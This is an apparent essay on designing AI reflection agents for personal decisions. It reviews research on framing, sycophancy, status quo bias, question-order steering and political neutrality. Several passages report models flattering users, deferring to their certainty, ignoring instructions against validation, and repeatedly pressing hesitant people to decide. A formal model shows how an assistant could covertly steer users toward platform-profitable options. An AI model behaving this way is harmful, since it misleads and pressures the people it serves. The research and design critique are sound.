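Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested how the wording of a question affects the positions models take, using ten models and ten contested political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and scored the models' positions on a five-point scale. On average, the positions moved 0.74 points toward the side whose terms the question used. In a separate test, they wrote questions around opposing assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow, and the models' positions differed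 by 1.14 points on average.

Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of the pairs for seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. For nine of the ten models, the terms affected multiple-choice answers more than free text.

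Some of this may be reasonable. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't strictly equivalent, so a model may be answering a slightly different question in each version. But a reversal is harder to defend, because the policy was the same in both.

The form of a message matters as well as its vocabulary. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."). Three models replied to all the versions, and two grader models scored the replies for sycophancy, combining five signs that included excessive agreement and flattery.

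The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, and their scores were 24 percentage points higher for the other forms. Part of that gap was probably unavoidable, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. But this can't explain why scores also rose with the user's certainty, from statements to beliefs to convictions. Scores were also higher for hobbies and relationships than for medical topics, which is a concern for an assistant that helps with personal decisions. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are no longer current, and the two newer ones were much less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

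Neither study had a model write options for someone, but a model that adopts a user's vocabulary and defers to their certainty will probably do the same when it drafts a list. Suppose someone writes, "I can't abandon my partner for a salary." "Abandon" is a loaded term that assumes what the move would mean, and "can't" expresses a conviction. If the assistant then offers "put your partner first" and "put the salary first", it presents the person's own framing as if it were an independent view of the choice. The person is likely to find that framing apt, which makes it harder to question.

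Dubois and colleagues also tested a remedy that designers can adopt, in which a model rewrites the user's statement as a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and a second model received only the question. For the job offer, the first model might pass on, "Should this person take a better-paid job in another city if their partner prefers to stay?" and the second would draft the options from that question.

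The drawback is that the second model gets no information about how the person feels, and "abandon" may be the most important word they wrote. The assistant can bring the word back by quoting the person: "You said taking the job would mean abandoning your partner. What makes it feel that way?" Quoting the word presents it as the person's own description and keeps it out of the option labels.

### The advantage of the option already in place

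Turning the job down differs from the other three options because it leaves things as they are. People often favor an arrangement because it already exists, a tendency called status quo bias. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large national sample rated a town layout designed to put walking and cycling ahead of driving. People who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than people who read that it was already in place. This difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

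In October 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots behave similarly, based on *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. Its main result, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), is that models recommended going ahead with 70% of plans that were already in place and 34% of new ones.

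ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) explains how the researchers got those figures. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%, and presented every version once as a new initiative and once as an existing one. Six models gave 28,800 answers. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

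Whether a policy exists is a fact, so this isn't strictly equivalency framing. An existing policy has been tried, and repealing it has its own drawbacks, so a moderate preference for keeping it could be sensible. A simpler cause may be a tendency to say no. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models lean toward answering "no", even when a question is reworded so that "yes" would mean the same thing. A model with that tendency would reject both the turbine pause and its repeal, even without a preference for existing policies. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking whether to keep the policy.

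The tendency also wasn't general. According to ScholarPeer, the researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating, and they called a similar result for electric cars tentative. So the findings don't show that an assistant will favor staying in the old city. Still, a designer can easily guard against both possible causes by avoiding yes-or-no questions such as "Should you leave?" and by describing staying as a choice with its own consequences. An assistant can also reverse the situation by asking, "If you already lived there and had this job, would you give it up to move here?" Someone who would stay put in either city learns that part of their reluctance is about moving itself, which may be a good reason to stay, since moving is expensive and tiring.

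### "It's not X, it's Y"

Models often correct a view that nobody has expressed. A typical example is "This isn't about the money, it's about your relationship," which sets up a dichotomy and picks a side in the same sentence.

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version of this construction in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. The models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as human writers. Of the 307 uses the researchers classified, 45.9% served a purpose and 52.8% were correct but unneeded, usually because nothing in the context had suggested X or the answer had already dismissed X. Only four were wrong. In a small sample of 33 human uses, 63.6% served a purpose.

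*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that the related English phrase "rather than" appeared about seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. It was more common still in papers that GPT models wrote for the comparison. Training may encourage the habit. Peng and colleagues tested five reward models, which score answers to help train other models. Three of the five scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties, even where the correction wasn't needed.

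These studies measure how often models use the construction, but they don't show that it changes what readers believe or choose. The nearest thing to evidence about readers comes from the English study, in which two of the researchers labeled individual uses without knowing the source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, but seldom agreed on which ones.

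The case for removing the phrase from a reflection agent therefore rests on its meaning. "This isn't about the money" is a claim about the person's motives that may be false. Designers can use Peng and colleagues' criteria to check whether the person or the context has raised X, and whether rejecting X tells the person anything new. If the person asked, "Am I just being greedy?", an assistant has some reason to discuss greed. Otherwise it should leave out the denial and ask about Y directly.

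### One question rewritten

Suppose the person writes, "The money would be great, but I'd be abandoning my partner." The assistant has settled on the four options and is about to ask which to discuss first. The table compares a poor version of its question with a better one. Nobody has tested this rewrite, and most of the evidence behind it comes from surveys.

| Before | After | Reason for the change |
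|---|---|---|
| "So this isn't really about the money, it's about loyalty." | (Removed) | The person had just said that the money matters, so the denial is probably false. |
| "Don't you think it would help to start with one of these?" | "Which of these would you like to think through first?" | The tag asks for agreement. The new question asks for a choice of topic. |
| "Keep the life you've built here" | "You both live here, and you do your present job" | The old label makes staying sound like protecting something and doesn't mention turning down the job. |
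| "Ask to work remotely" | "You both live here, and you do the new job remotely" | The old label names a request, while the others name results. Now every option says who lives where and which job the person does. |
| "Spend five days a week apart" | "You live there from Monday to Friday and here at weekends, and you do the new job" | The old label counts only the days apart. The new one covers the whole week. |
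| "Uproot your partner" | "You both live in the new city, and you do the new job" | The old label builds on the word "abandoning" and assumes that the partner would be moving unwillingly. |
| Staying always comes first | The order is random | The first option on a screen has an advantage, and staying may already have one. |

The new labels are duller and longer. On a screen they take a few more seconds to read, but someone who hears them may have forgotten the first by the time the assistant reaches the fourth. A voice assistant would do better to ask which possibilities the person is considering and then mention any they left out.

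## Choosing the next question, and what to do when someone hesitates

Once the person with the job offer has seen the four options, the assistant must choose its next question. It could compare two options or ask about just one, as in "Would you like to live apart some of the time, or something else?" Each answer usually removes options from the conversation, so an assistant can steer someone by the order of its questions even if it words each one fairly.

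### "This one, or something else?"

Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) describe this kind of steering mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation*. In their model, every item on a list has one value for the user and another for the platform that runs the assistant. The user doesn't know these values at the start. Each question divides the remaining items into groups, and the user gets a sense of how good each group is on average. The user picks the group with the highest average, and the assistant divides that group again. This repeats until one item is left.

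Suppose the four options would be worth this much to the person if they could try them all:

| Option | Value to the person |
|---|---|
| A: stay and work remotely | 10 |
| B: live apart some of the time | 6 |
| C: move together | 1 |
| D: turn the job down | 1 |

If the assistant asks, "B, or something else?", the person compares B's value, 6, with the average of the other three, (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4. They pick B, and the conversation ends. If it asks, "A, or something else?", they compare A's value, 10, with (6 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 2.7 and pick A. The person's values are the same in both conversations, and only the option the assistant named first has changed.

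No series of questions can end in C or D. The four options average 4.5, so however the assistant divides them, at least one group must average 4.5 or more. The person picks the group with the highest average at every question, so the average of the remaining options never falls. The last option must therefore be worth at least 4.5, and C and D are both worth less.

This gives the user only limited protection. Suppose the best option is worth 9, another is worth 3 and the remaining two are worth nothing. The question "The one worth 3, or something else?" would then produce a tie, because the other three options average 3. The model breaks ties in the platform's favor, so the user would end up with 3 instead of 9.

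They also wouldn't know it. Banchio and colleagues prove that users in the model never wish they had picked another group from an earlier question. Someone who chose B correctly judged that 6 is more than 4, but never found out that the group valued at 4 included a 10.

Dividing the options evenly is safer in this example because all three ways of splitting them into pairs lead to A. For instance, A and C average 5.5, while B and D average 3.5. A system that chose questions by information gain would also favor an even split if it considered the four options equally likely. But an even split can still fail. If C were worth 6, pairing A with D would eliminate the best option, because B and C would average 6 and A and D only 5.5.

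The platform doesn't know the user's values, so it can't tell which question will lead to the item it profits from most. Any fixed order of questions can work out very badly for it. Banchio and colleagues show that its best policy is to propose one item at a time, choosing at random but favoring the more profitable ones. With n items, the platform can then expect at least 1/(n − 1) of what it would have earned if it had known the user's values and asked the most profitable question. With four items, that is at least a third.

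This result guarantees the platform's payoff but not any benefit to the user. Banchio and colleagues point out that the platform's aim need not be profit and could be safety or exposure to varied sources. They describe the paper as a theoretical exercise and do not claim that the policies are practical.

They also consider what happens when users can leave or the platform can hide items. If users may have a better option elsewhere, the platform must sometimes show a longer list, because users who see nothing good enough will leave. But if users would stay regardless and don't know about the hidden items, the platform does best by showing only the item it earns most from. A reflection agent could easily be in that position without intending it, because someone who has never thought of working remotely won't leave when the agent fails to mention it.

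### Whether people would answer this way

People's answers depend largely on what they think "something else" includes. Someone who has just read the four options knows that remote work is one of them, and would probably judge "something else" by the best option it includes. They would turn down B and reach A a question or two later. Averaging is more plausible when people can't tell what a group contains, as with "Do you want a big change or a small one?"

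People may also like large groups of options for their own sake. *Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments* (2006) examines why consumers prefer a bigger selection even when it weakens their preferences and makes them more likely to put off choosing. It proposes that they overestimate how much variety they will need, and that this depends on how prominent the later choice is in their minds. A liking for variety would draw people toward "something else", so the question about B would no longer reliably lead to B. An assistant can make the later choice more prominent by describing it: "If it's something else, we could look at working remotely, moving together or turning the job down."

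In the model, users also can't answer in their own words. In a real conversation, the person could reply, "Couldn't I do it from here?", which would end the steering. The model therefore fits a card with two buttons better than a chat. It may still apply to some chats, because people tend to pick from the answers a question offers even when they could give another.

### The job held back until last

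An assistant can avoid the vague "something else" by naming both options in every question. Someone with consistent preferences then reaches their favorite whatever order the options come in, because the favorite wins every comparison it is in. But a sensible way of comparing options can produce inconsistent preferences.

Suppose the person has job offers from a bank, a hospital and a school, and could also keep their present job. They rank the four jobs on each of three criteria (1 is best). Whenever the assistant names two jobs, they pick the one that ranks better on at least two criteria.

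| | Present job | Bank | Hospital | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The work itself | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Time with their partner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Leave the present job aside for a moment. The bank beats the hospital on pay and time, the hospital beats the school on pay and the work, and the school beats the bank on the work and time. The preferences run in a circle, so the job that the assistant holds back wins:

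- "Bank or hospital?" leads to the bank, which then loses to the school.
- "Hospital or school?" leads to the hospital, which then loses to the bank.
- "School or bank?" leads to the school, which then loses to the hospital.

The problem gets worse if the assistant starts from the person's present job. It can ask, "Would you rather have your present job or the school?" The person picks the school, which is better on the work and time, then prefers the hospital to the school and the bank to the hospital. After three reasonable answers, the person is about to join the bank, which is worse than their present job on all three criteria.

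Economists know this pattern from voting, where three voters take the place of the three criteria. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rankings to illustrate the power of a chair who decides what comes up for a vote. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that such a chair can often get any outcome from voters who consider only the vote in front of them. Later work found that voters who look ahead can limit the chair's power, but assumed that the chair fixes the order of proposals in advance.

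Ali and colleagues let the chair choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, just as an assistant chooses each question after seeing the last answer. The chair then gets her favorite outcome even when voters look ahead, provided there are enough rounds and, whatever the current proposal, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. In the example, voters know at the first vote that accepting the school will eventually lead to the bank and that rejecting it will lead to the hospital. A majority prefers the bank to the hospital, so it accepts the school.

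One person is harder to steer with a series of questions than three voters are, because someone who saw where the questions were leading could compare the bank with their present job and stop. But they would have to think of that comparison themselves, since the assistant never asks for it.

It is unclear how often people's preferences are really circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experiments and theory that circular preferences occur in many economic situations. Later researchers have questioned such evidence, because someone who is just unsure can give inconsistent answers that look circular. Most people want their preferences to be consistent, and it bothers them to learn that they aren't.

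Order can matter even when a person's choices are inconsistent only by chance. *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (Hauser, 1986) analyzes several rules for choices that are partly random. Under the simplest, the odds between two options match their values, so an option worth 10 beats one worth 6 in 10 of every 16 tries. If the four options from the earlier example, with the same values, compete in a knockout tournament, working remotely wins 57% of the time when it meets living apart in the opening round, and 61% when they can meet only in the final. An effect of that size would matter more to a company with a million customers than to one person with a job offer.

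Field experiments show that order also affects real purchases. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues varied the order in which customers chose the features of custom-made suits and cars. The order changed the suits customers designed and the price of the cars they bought, because it made them more or less likely to accept the option the company suggested.

An assistant can't be sure which position favors an option, though. Arad points to several psychological mechanisms that could make an option more attractive once someone has chosen it. These would favor an option chosen in an early question over one introduced later, which is the reverse of what happens in the circle. A designer who can't predict the direction of the effect can still let people return to options they have set aside.

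### An agent that kept asking people to decide

The best evidence on how repeated questions affect people comes from a randomized trial by Serena Soh and colleagues. Young adults in the United States spent four days thinking about their careers, some with a reflection agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and others by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. On successive days they chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Soh and colleagues ran the trial with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277 people, of whom 224 finished.

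Daily surveys showed benefits in both formats. By the end, however, people in the national sample who had used the agent were slightly less settled than those who had written alone. The table gives the differences as standardized coefficients (β), where 0 means no difference and a positive figure means agent users scored higher.

| Outcome | β |
|---|---|
| Exploring their commitments in depth | −.08 |
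| Identifying with their commitments | −.07 |
| Committing to a career | −.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −.05 |
| Doubting their career plans | +.04 |
| Being flexible about their career | +.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −.08 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers, one month later | +.13 |

These effects are small, and in the student sample the differences were not statistically significant. More doubt counts as a worse result because the program was meant to help people commit to a path, but someone about to accept the wrong job might be better off with more doubt and a broader search.

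Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined all 17,930 turns of the conversations to find out what the agent had done. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper for the 2027 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, they labeled each of the agent's turns for nine kinds of move. These included open questions, praise, advice, challenges and the demand to decide, in which the agent asks the person to settle on one option. They also rated how sure people sounded, from 1 to 5.

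Two people first labeled the same 200 turns independently. Nepal and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was .80 for demands to decide and at least .65 for ten of the twelve labels. Challenges were the hardest to recognize, with a kappa of only .34, partly because they were rare. Nepal and colleagues then tested four language models on the turns where the two people had agreed, and labeled everything else with the models that did about as well as a second human.

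The agent followed instructions that could be checked by counting. When it was told to limit replies to two sentences, 72% of its replies complied. It mostly ignored instructions about its manner. The prompt for the national sample told it not to validate everything automatically, but it praised people in 52% of its turns. The same prompt asked for gently challenging questions, but the agent challenged people in 1.2% of its turns, about as rarely as in the student study, where the prompt hadn't asked for challenges.

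The praise had no detectable effect on how people fared, but the demands to decide did. In the national sample, the agent made about ten demands per person, and nearly half came with praise, often for one of the options.

In one exchange, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying broadly would work best for landing a better-paying job. The person said a combination. The agent agreed and asked which one they would realistically try first. The person guessed they would reach out for advice, "maybe next week".

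The agent had posed a false dichotomy, received the right answer, and repeated the question. In about 15% of answers to its demands for a decision, people combined the options or said they didn't know. The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people sounded less certain of those commitments than of any others (3.8 out of 5, about half a point lower). One in nine of the exchanges ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration.

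People who received more demands to decide had more doubts about their plans at the end of the study (β = .25, 95% CI .14 to .36). The analysis covered 107 people and adjusted for their earlier doubts, age and gender. The association remained after accounting for how much they wrote and how long they spent.

This finding is correlational, and causation could easily run the other way. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so those who became unsure during the program would have received more demands and ended with more doubt even if the demands had done no harm. Adjusting for doubts they had at the start doesn't rule this out. Nepal and colleagues accept that indecision could explain part of the association. They call pressure to decide the best-supported explanation in their data, but not a proven cause.

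There are other reasons for caution:

- Of the 32 associations they tested between the agent's or the person's behavior and the final outcomes, this was the only one that survived correction for the number of tests.
- It fell to .13 when they left out the planning day, which had the most demands.
- In the student sample it was .10, which could be due to chance.
- Repeated demands on their own had no significant association with doubt (β = .12). The case against asking twice therefore rests mainly on the weak commitments that followed.

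Pressure to decide also can't explain why agent users ended less committed than people who wrote alone. If anything, those who received more demands made slightly more commitments. People didn't seem confused by the conversations either, since they tended to sound more certain at the end of a session than at the beginning. The cause was probably something common to all the conversations, such as having to answer to something that responds.

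That last idea has some support from older research, which found that people are polite to computers and often treat them as social partners. Someone who writes "both" on a form can go on to the next question, but in a chat the agent replies, and repeating "both" can feel uncooperative. An experiment could test this explanation by randomly assigning people to agents that accept a first "I don't know" or agents that ask again. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may press people less or challenge them more.

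### Whether the assistant may bring up something new

Once an assistant stops asking for a decision, it can ask people more about the concerns they have already raised, or it can introduce new considerations. New considerations may lead to a better option, but introducing them also gives the assistant more influence over what people think about. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which let models do this, people's values shifted temporarily.

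In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries to broaden people's thinking without giving them its own ideas. They tested it with 128 people facing a real decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or move to another city. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to an agent for at least ten turns. Nobody asked them to reach a decision.

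The agent sorted each person's thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It counted the separate thoughts in each category and assessed how far the person had developed them. It then asked about a neglected category or followed up on an undeveloped thought.

The underlying model was instructed to "avoid introducing new viewpoints" in its follow-up questions. The broadening questions came from a fixed list the researchers had written. One is about the external constraints that make the decision difficult, and another is about the emotions that come up. These questions name a kind of consideration, and people fill in the content themselves.

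The comparison agent used the same model and had the same aims, including the rule about new viewpoints, but it kept no record of which categories people had covered. Of those who used the full version, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the comparison agent. The scripted questions ask about gut feelings and what your heart wants in nearly those words, which weakens this evidence. Similar shares of the two groups (72% and 79%) said the questions had helped them elaborate on their thoughts.

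The researchers also counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. People who talked to the comparison agent used more reasoning words (d = 0.51) and fewer emotional ones (d = 0.35) than people who used the full version. So an assistant can change how someone discusses a decision just by repeatedly asking for reasons, even if it introduces no viewpoints.

Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that the full version preserved people's own styles of thinking, but their figures only partly support this. People who began with the most intuitive or emotional language later used less of it, and the decline was about the same with either agent. Some of the decline may have been a natural drift toward the average.

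A ban on new viewpoints makes the person with the job offer more likely to overlook an option. The question "What external constraints are posing challenges?" may well bring up the partner's father, but it is unlikely to make them think of remote work if they believe the employer would never allow it.

The ban makes sense for follow-up questions, where the assistant is supposed to explore the person's own thought, but less sense for the whole conversation. An assistant could begin with a broad question about a neglected category. If that brings up nothing new, it could add one possibility and say where it came from: "You haven't mentioned working remotely. I don't know whether your employer would agree, but is it worth asking?"

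GPT-4o rarely challenged anyone when instructed to, so it is hard to leave the model to judge how often to offer a new option. Nepal and colleagues suggest giving a second model only the task of producing one counterpoint per session, so that designers can count how many reach the user. This arrangement would also work for new options.

The person may also have left something out on purpose. Tarvirdians and colleagues designed their agent to respect this. If the person says, "I'm not going to discuss my partner's father," the agent should leave the subject alone, even if family is the least explored category by its count.

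Ten of the 128 participants complained that they had wanted advice or that the agent only asked questions. A reflection agent should therefore say at the start that it won't recommend a decision, so people who want a recommendation can look elsewhere.

### When someone hesitates, refuses to choose or wants to go back

An assistant should ask for a decision once and accept "I don't know" as an answer, as Nepal and colleagues propose. They also propose two rules that a program can check before it sends a reply. The assistant shouldn't praise an option in the same turn in which it asks someone to choose, and it shouldn't try to pull the choices together until the end of the session. A designer can also cap how often the assistant asks for a decision in a session, and for many conversations the cap should be zero, since the person came to think.

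The assistant can accept the answer and still continue the conversation. People hesitate for different reasons, and the assistant can ask about the reason without repeating the demand: "We can leave that open. Is there something you'd want to find out first?" If the person doesn't know whether the employer allows remote work, the assistant can help them write to the employer and ask. If they can't imagine living apart, talking through an ordinary week is more useful. If they are tired of the subject, the assistant can stop.

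A deadline is a reason to mention the decision again only if the deadline is real. In the voting model, a deadline strengthens the chair, and Ali and colleagues note that a strategic chair gains from "inventing excuses" to set one. If the employer wants an answer by Friday, the assistant can say so and ask how the person would like to use the time. It shouldn't use the end of the session as a reason to press for an answer.

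**Refusing the choice.** When someone answers "both", the assistant should first ask what doing both would look like. The person in the audit who wanted to seek advice and apply broadly could have done both in the same week. If the options exclude each other, the assistant can explain why once, without demanding that the person resolve the conflict: "The bank and the hospital both want you full-time, so you couldn't take both. What would you be giving up with each?"

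An answer of "neither" calls for a different response because the person has rejected the question itself. Offering another pair would probably repeat the mistake. It's better to return to an open question, such as "What would be a better way to put it?", and stop using the rejected terms. If the person says that career and relationship can't be separated, the assistant shouldn't later report that they "chose career" just because they talked about the salary first.

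People should be able to go back to options they have turned down. In the bank example, three questions led to a job that the person had never compared with their current one. The assistant could catch this by asking them to compare the remaining option with each one they turned down. With four options, this takes at most two more questions, because the remaining option has already won at least one comparison.

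If the answers form a circle, the assistant can describe it: "You preferred the school to your present job, the hospital to the school and the bank to the hospital, but you'd rather keep your present job than join the bank." Many people will want to change one of their answers. Others may realize that pay, the work and time with their partner favor different jobs, and that they haven't decided which matters most. The assistant can then ask about those criteria, which is more useful than comparing the jobs again in another order.

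Steering is also harder when people can reopen a question. Ali and colleagues cite models of voting without a final round, in which unlimited reconsideration severely restricts the chair's power. Those models concern legislatures, but part of the reasoning also applies to assistants. An assistant gains little from ordering its questions strategically if the person can undo any answer.

It helps to wait before returning to a question. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) measured how people valued various features of a job before they saw a choice between jobs, when they decided, and again after a delay. By the time people decided, their preferences had shifted to support the option they were choosing, but the shift later faded. Someone about to accept the offer may therefore say, sincerely, that weekends with their partner matter less than they had thought, and feel differently a few days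 later. If the employer's deadline allows, the assistant can suggest leaving the question for a day or two. When the person comes back, it should ask how much those weekends matter before reminding them which way they were leaning.

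## Choosing a standard of neutrality

An assistant that follows all of this advice still has to open with something. "What has been on your mind since the offer came?" is about as open as a question gets, but it still directs attention to the offer. A designer therefore can't promise that an assistant won't influence anyone, only that it will meet a narrower standard, such as equal treatment of both sides. A question can meet one such standard and fail another.

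### Why influence is unavoidable

The best-known argument that nobody can present a choice neutrally comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They imagine the director of a city's school cafeterias, who learns that the placement of food affects what children take. She has to arrange the food somehow, whether to make the children healthier, to raise profits, to reward the suppliers who pay the biggest bribes, or at random. She can't be neutral by giving the children what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the arrangement.

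An assistant that tries to ask only about what a person already cares about has the same problem, because its first question affects what the person says they care about.

Some ways of framing a choice are better than others. Arranging a cafeteria's food to favor suppliers who pay bribes is worse than arranging it at random, though both influence what the children choose. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that designers should steer people toward what would make them better off by their own judgment. The cafeteria director can do that to some extent, since most people want to be healthy. An assistant doesn't know whether a person who is considering a move should go, so it needs a standard for how it asks about the move that doesn't depend on what the person decides.

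Having no effect on people's choices isn't a sensible goal either. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) call an AI system that never changes anyone's political views pathological, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change those views. With the job offer, an assistant trying not to affect the decision couldn't mention that the person would lose their company shares by leaving within two years.

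### Treating both sides equally

The simplest standard is to treat opposite sides the same, giving each the same number of reasons, the same tone and the same amount of help. A tester can check this without knowing the right answer, because favoritism shows up as a measurable difference.

A standard of equal treatment rules out favoritism between the two options in a question, but it doesn't establish whether they are the right options to offer. "Is this about your career or your relationship?" meets the standard because each side gets one word. "Are you being greedy or cowardly?" also meets it, because it insults both sides equally.

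A political question from the study by Stray and colleagues has the same weakness. The question is whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights" (the constitutional right to own guns). Supporters of each policy would recognize it as their own. But someone may want both background checks for every buyer and a broad right to own a handgun, so the question is a false dichotomy if it implies that people must choose.

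### Including every reasonable position

A designer could instead require a question to leave room for every reasonable position. Both questions fail this test, because the first leaves out a promise never to move again and the second leaves out people who want both policies. This standard is appealing because it targets the fault people are least able to notice.

Someone still has to decide which positions are reasonable. Stray and colleagues compare this to Wikipedia's editors deciding which views are too "fringe" to include. Those editors can argue about one article for months, but an assistant has to decide during the conversation. Length is another problem. Stray and colleagues describe an existing measure, OvertonScore, that gives an answer credit for each mainstream perspective it includes, so adding one always raises the score, even if the answer becomes too long to read.

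One proposal is to choose positions by how many people hold them. Under a rule called justified representation, if there is room for k positions and the population is n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar views is entitled to representation. With four positions and 1,000 people, the threshold is 250 people.

This rule is defensible in politics, where the aim is to represent people, but it works less well for a personal decision. If only one person in ten with this kind of job offer would end up working remotely, the rule could leave remote work off the list, even though it may be the best option for the person asking. An assistant helping one person should give more weight to whether an option is possible for them than to how popular it is.

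### False balance

Both standards can lead to false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. The usual example is news coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that about half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that the warming is entirely natural.

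Questions are especially prone to false balance. A reporter can give a weak position one sentence out of thirty, but a question that offers two options gives each of them half the space. Suppose a person deciding whether to change jobs has mentioned that the new employer hasn't paid its staff for three months. "Are you more drawn to the higher salary or to the security of your present job?" treats the higher salary as something the person can count on. The assistant should address the unpaid wages first, for example by asking, "You said the company is behind on wages. What would you need to find out before relying on the salary?"

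An assistant can also create a false balance among a person's own reasons. If someone has thought of nine reasons to go and one to stay, an assistant that insists on five of each has to drop four reasons to go and invent four to stay. An assistant can make sure the person has considered staying without making the two lists the same length.

People also complain of false balance when they simply reject the other side. In the study by Stray and colleagues, one participant responded to a balanced answer about tax-funded vouchers for private schools by writing that "there are not two sides of this coin". Equal space could mislead readers about whether vouchers improve test scores, which is a matter of evidence. But whether taxpayers should fund religious schools is mostly a matter of values, so an answer that presents both sides isn't falsely balanced just because someone finds one of them plainly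 wrong.

An assistant can address facts and values separately. For example, it could first explain what researchers know about whether a particular gun law reduces deaths, then ask how much restriction the person would accept for a reduction of that size. Stray and colleagues warn that facts and values are hard to separate in practice because people also disagree about which sources to trust.

### Approval from people who disagree

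Stray and colleagues draw on research on mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to let people on opposing sides trust the same source. They therefore call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it as much as possible and about equally.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval an answer gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would win more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Of the answers on the frontier, the neutral one, y*, has the smallest gap between the sides:

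y* = the answer y on the frontier with the lowest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Without the frontier, an assistant could achieve a perfect score by annoying everyone equally, for example by refusing to answer.

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, the death penalty and the minimum wage. For each issue, they turned ten Reddit posts into prompts, ranging from strongly in favor to strongly against. Five models answered all 200 prompts in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote three answers to each prompt, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs.

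The 7,434 American participants each stated their own position on four of the issues, then read one AI answer on each issue without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions the model received. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. On the approval scale, 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means "strongly agree".

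| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT 5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
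| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues. Each side approved of them only about 8% less than of answers that took its own side, and fairness ratings fell by at most 2%.

Grok's usual answers show why the frontier matters. The average gap between the two sides was as small as for the balanced answers, but both sides liked Grok's answers less. The gap was also small partly because opposite leanings cancelled out in the average. Liberals liked Grok's answers more on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives liked them more on others, such as deportation. The other four models' usual answers were more popular with liberals overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these leanings may have changed.

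The average also hides large drops in approval on some issues. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer on abortion 26% less than of the one that took their side, and liberals approved of the balanced answer on moving police funding to social services 14% less. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to seeing the other side's view at all.

The study provides good evidence that balanced approval is attainable, but the approval was lukewarm. A score of 0.68 is a little below "agree", and people on the other side rated even one-sided answers close to neutral. The neutral answer was the best of only eight, so a better one may exist.

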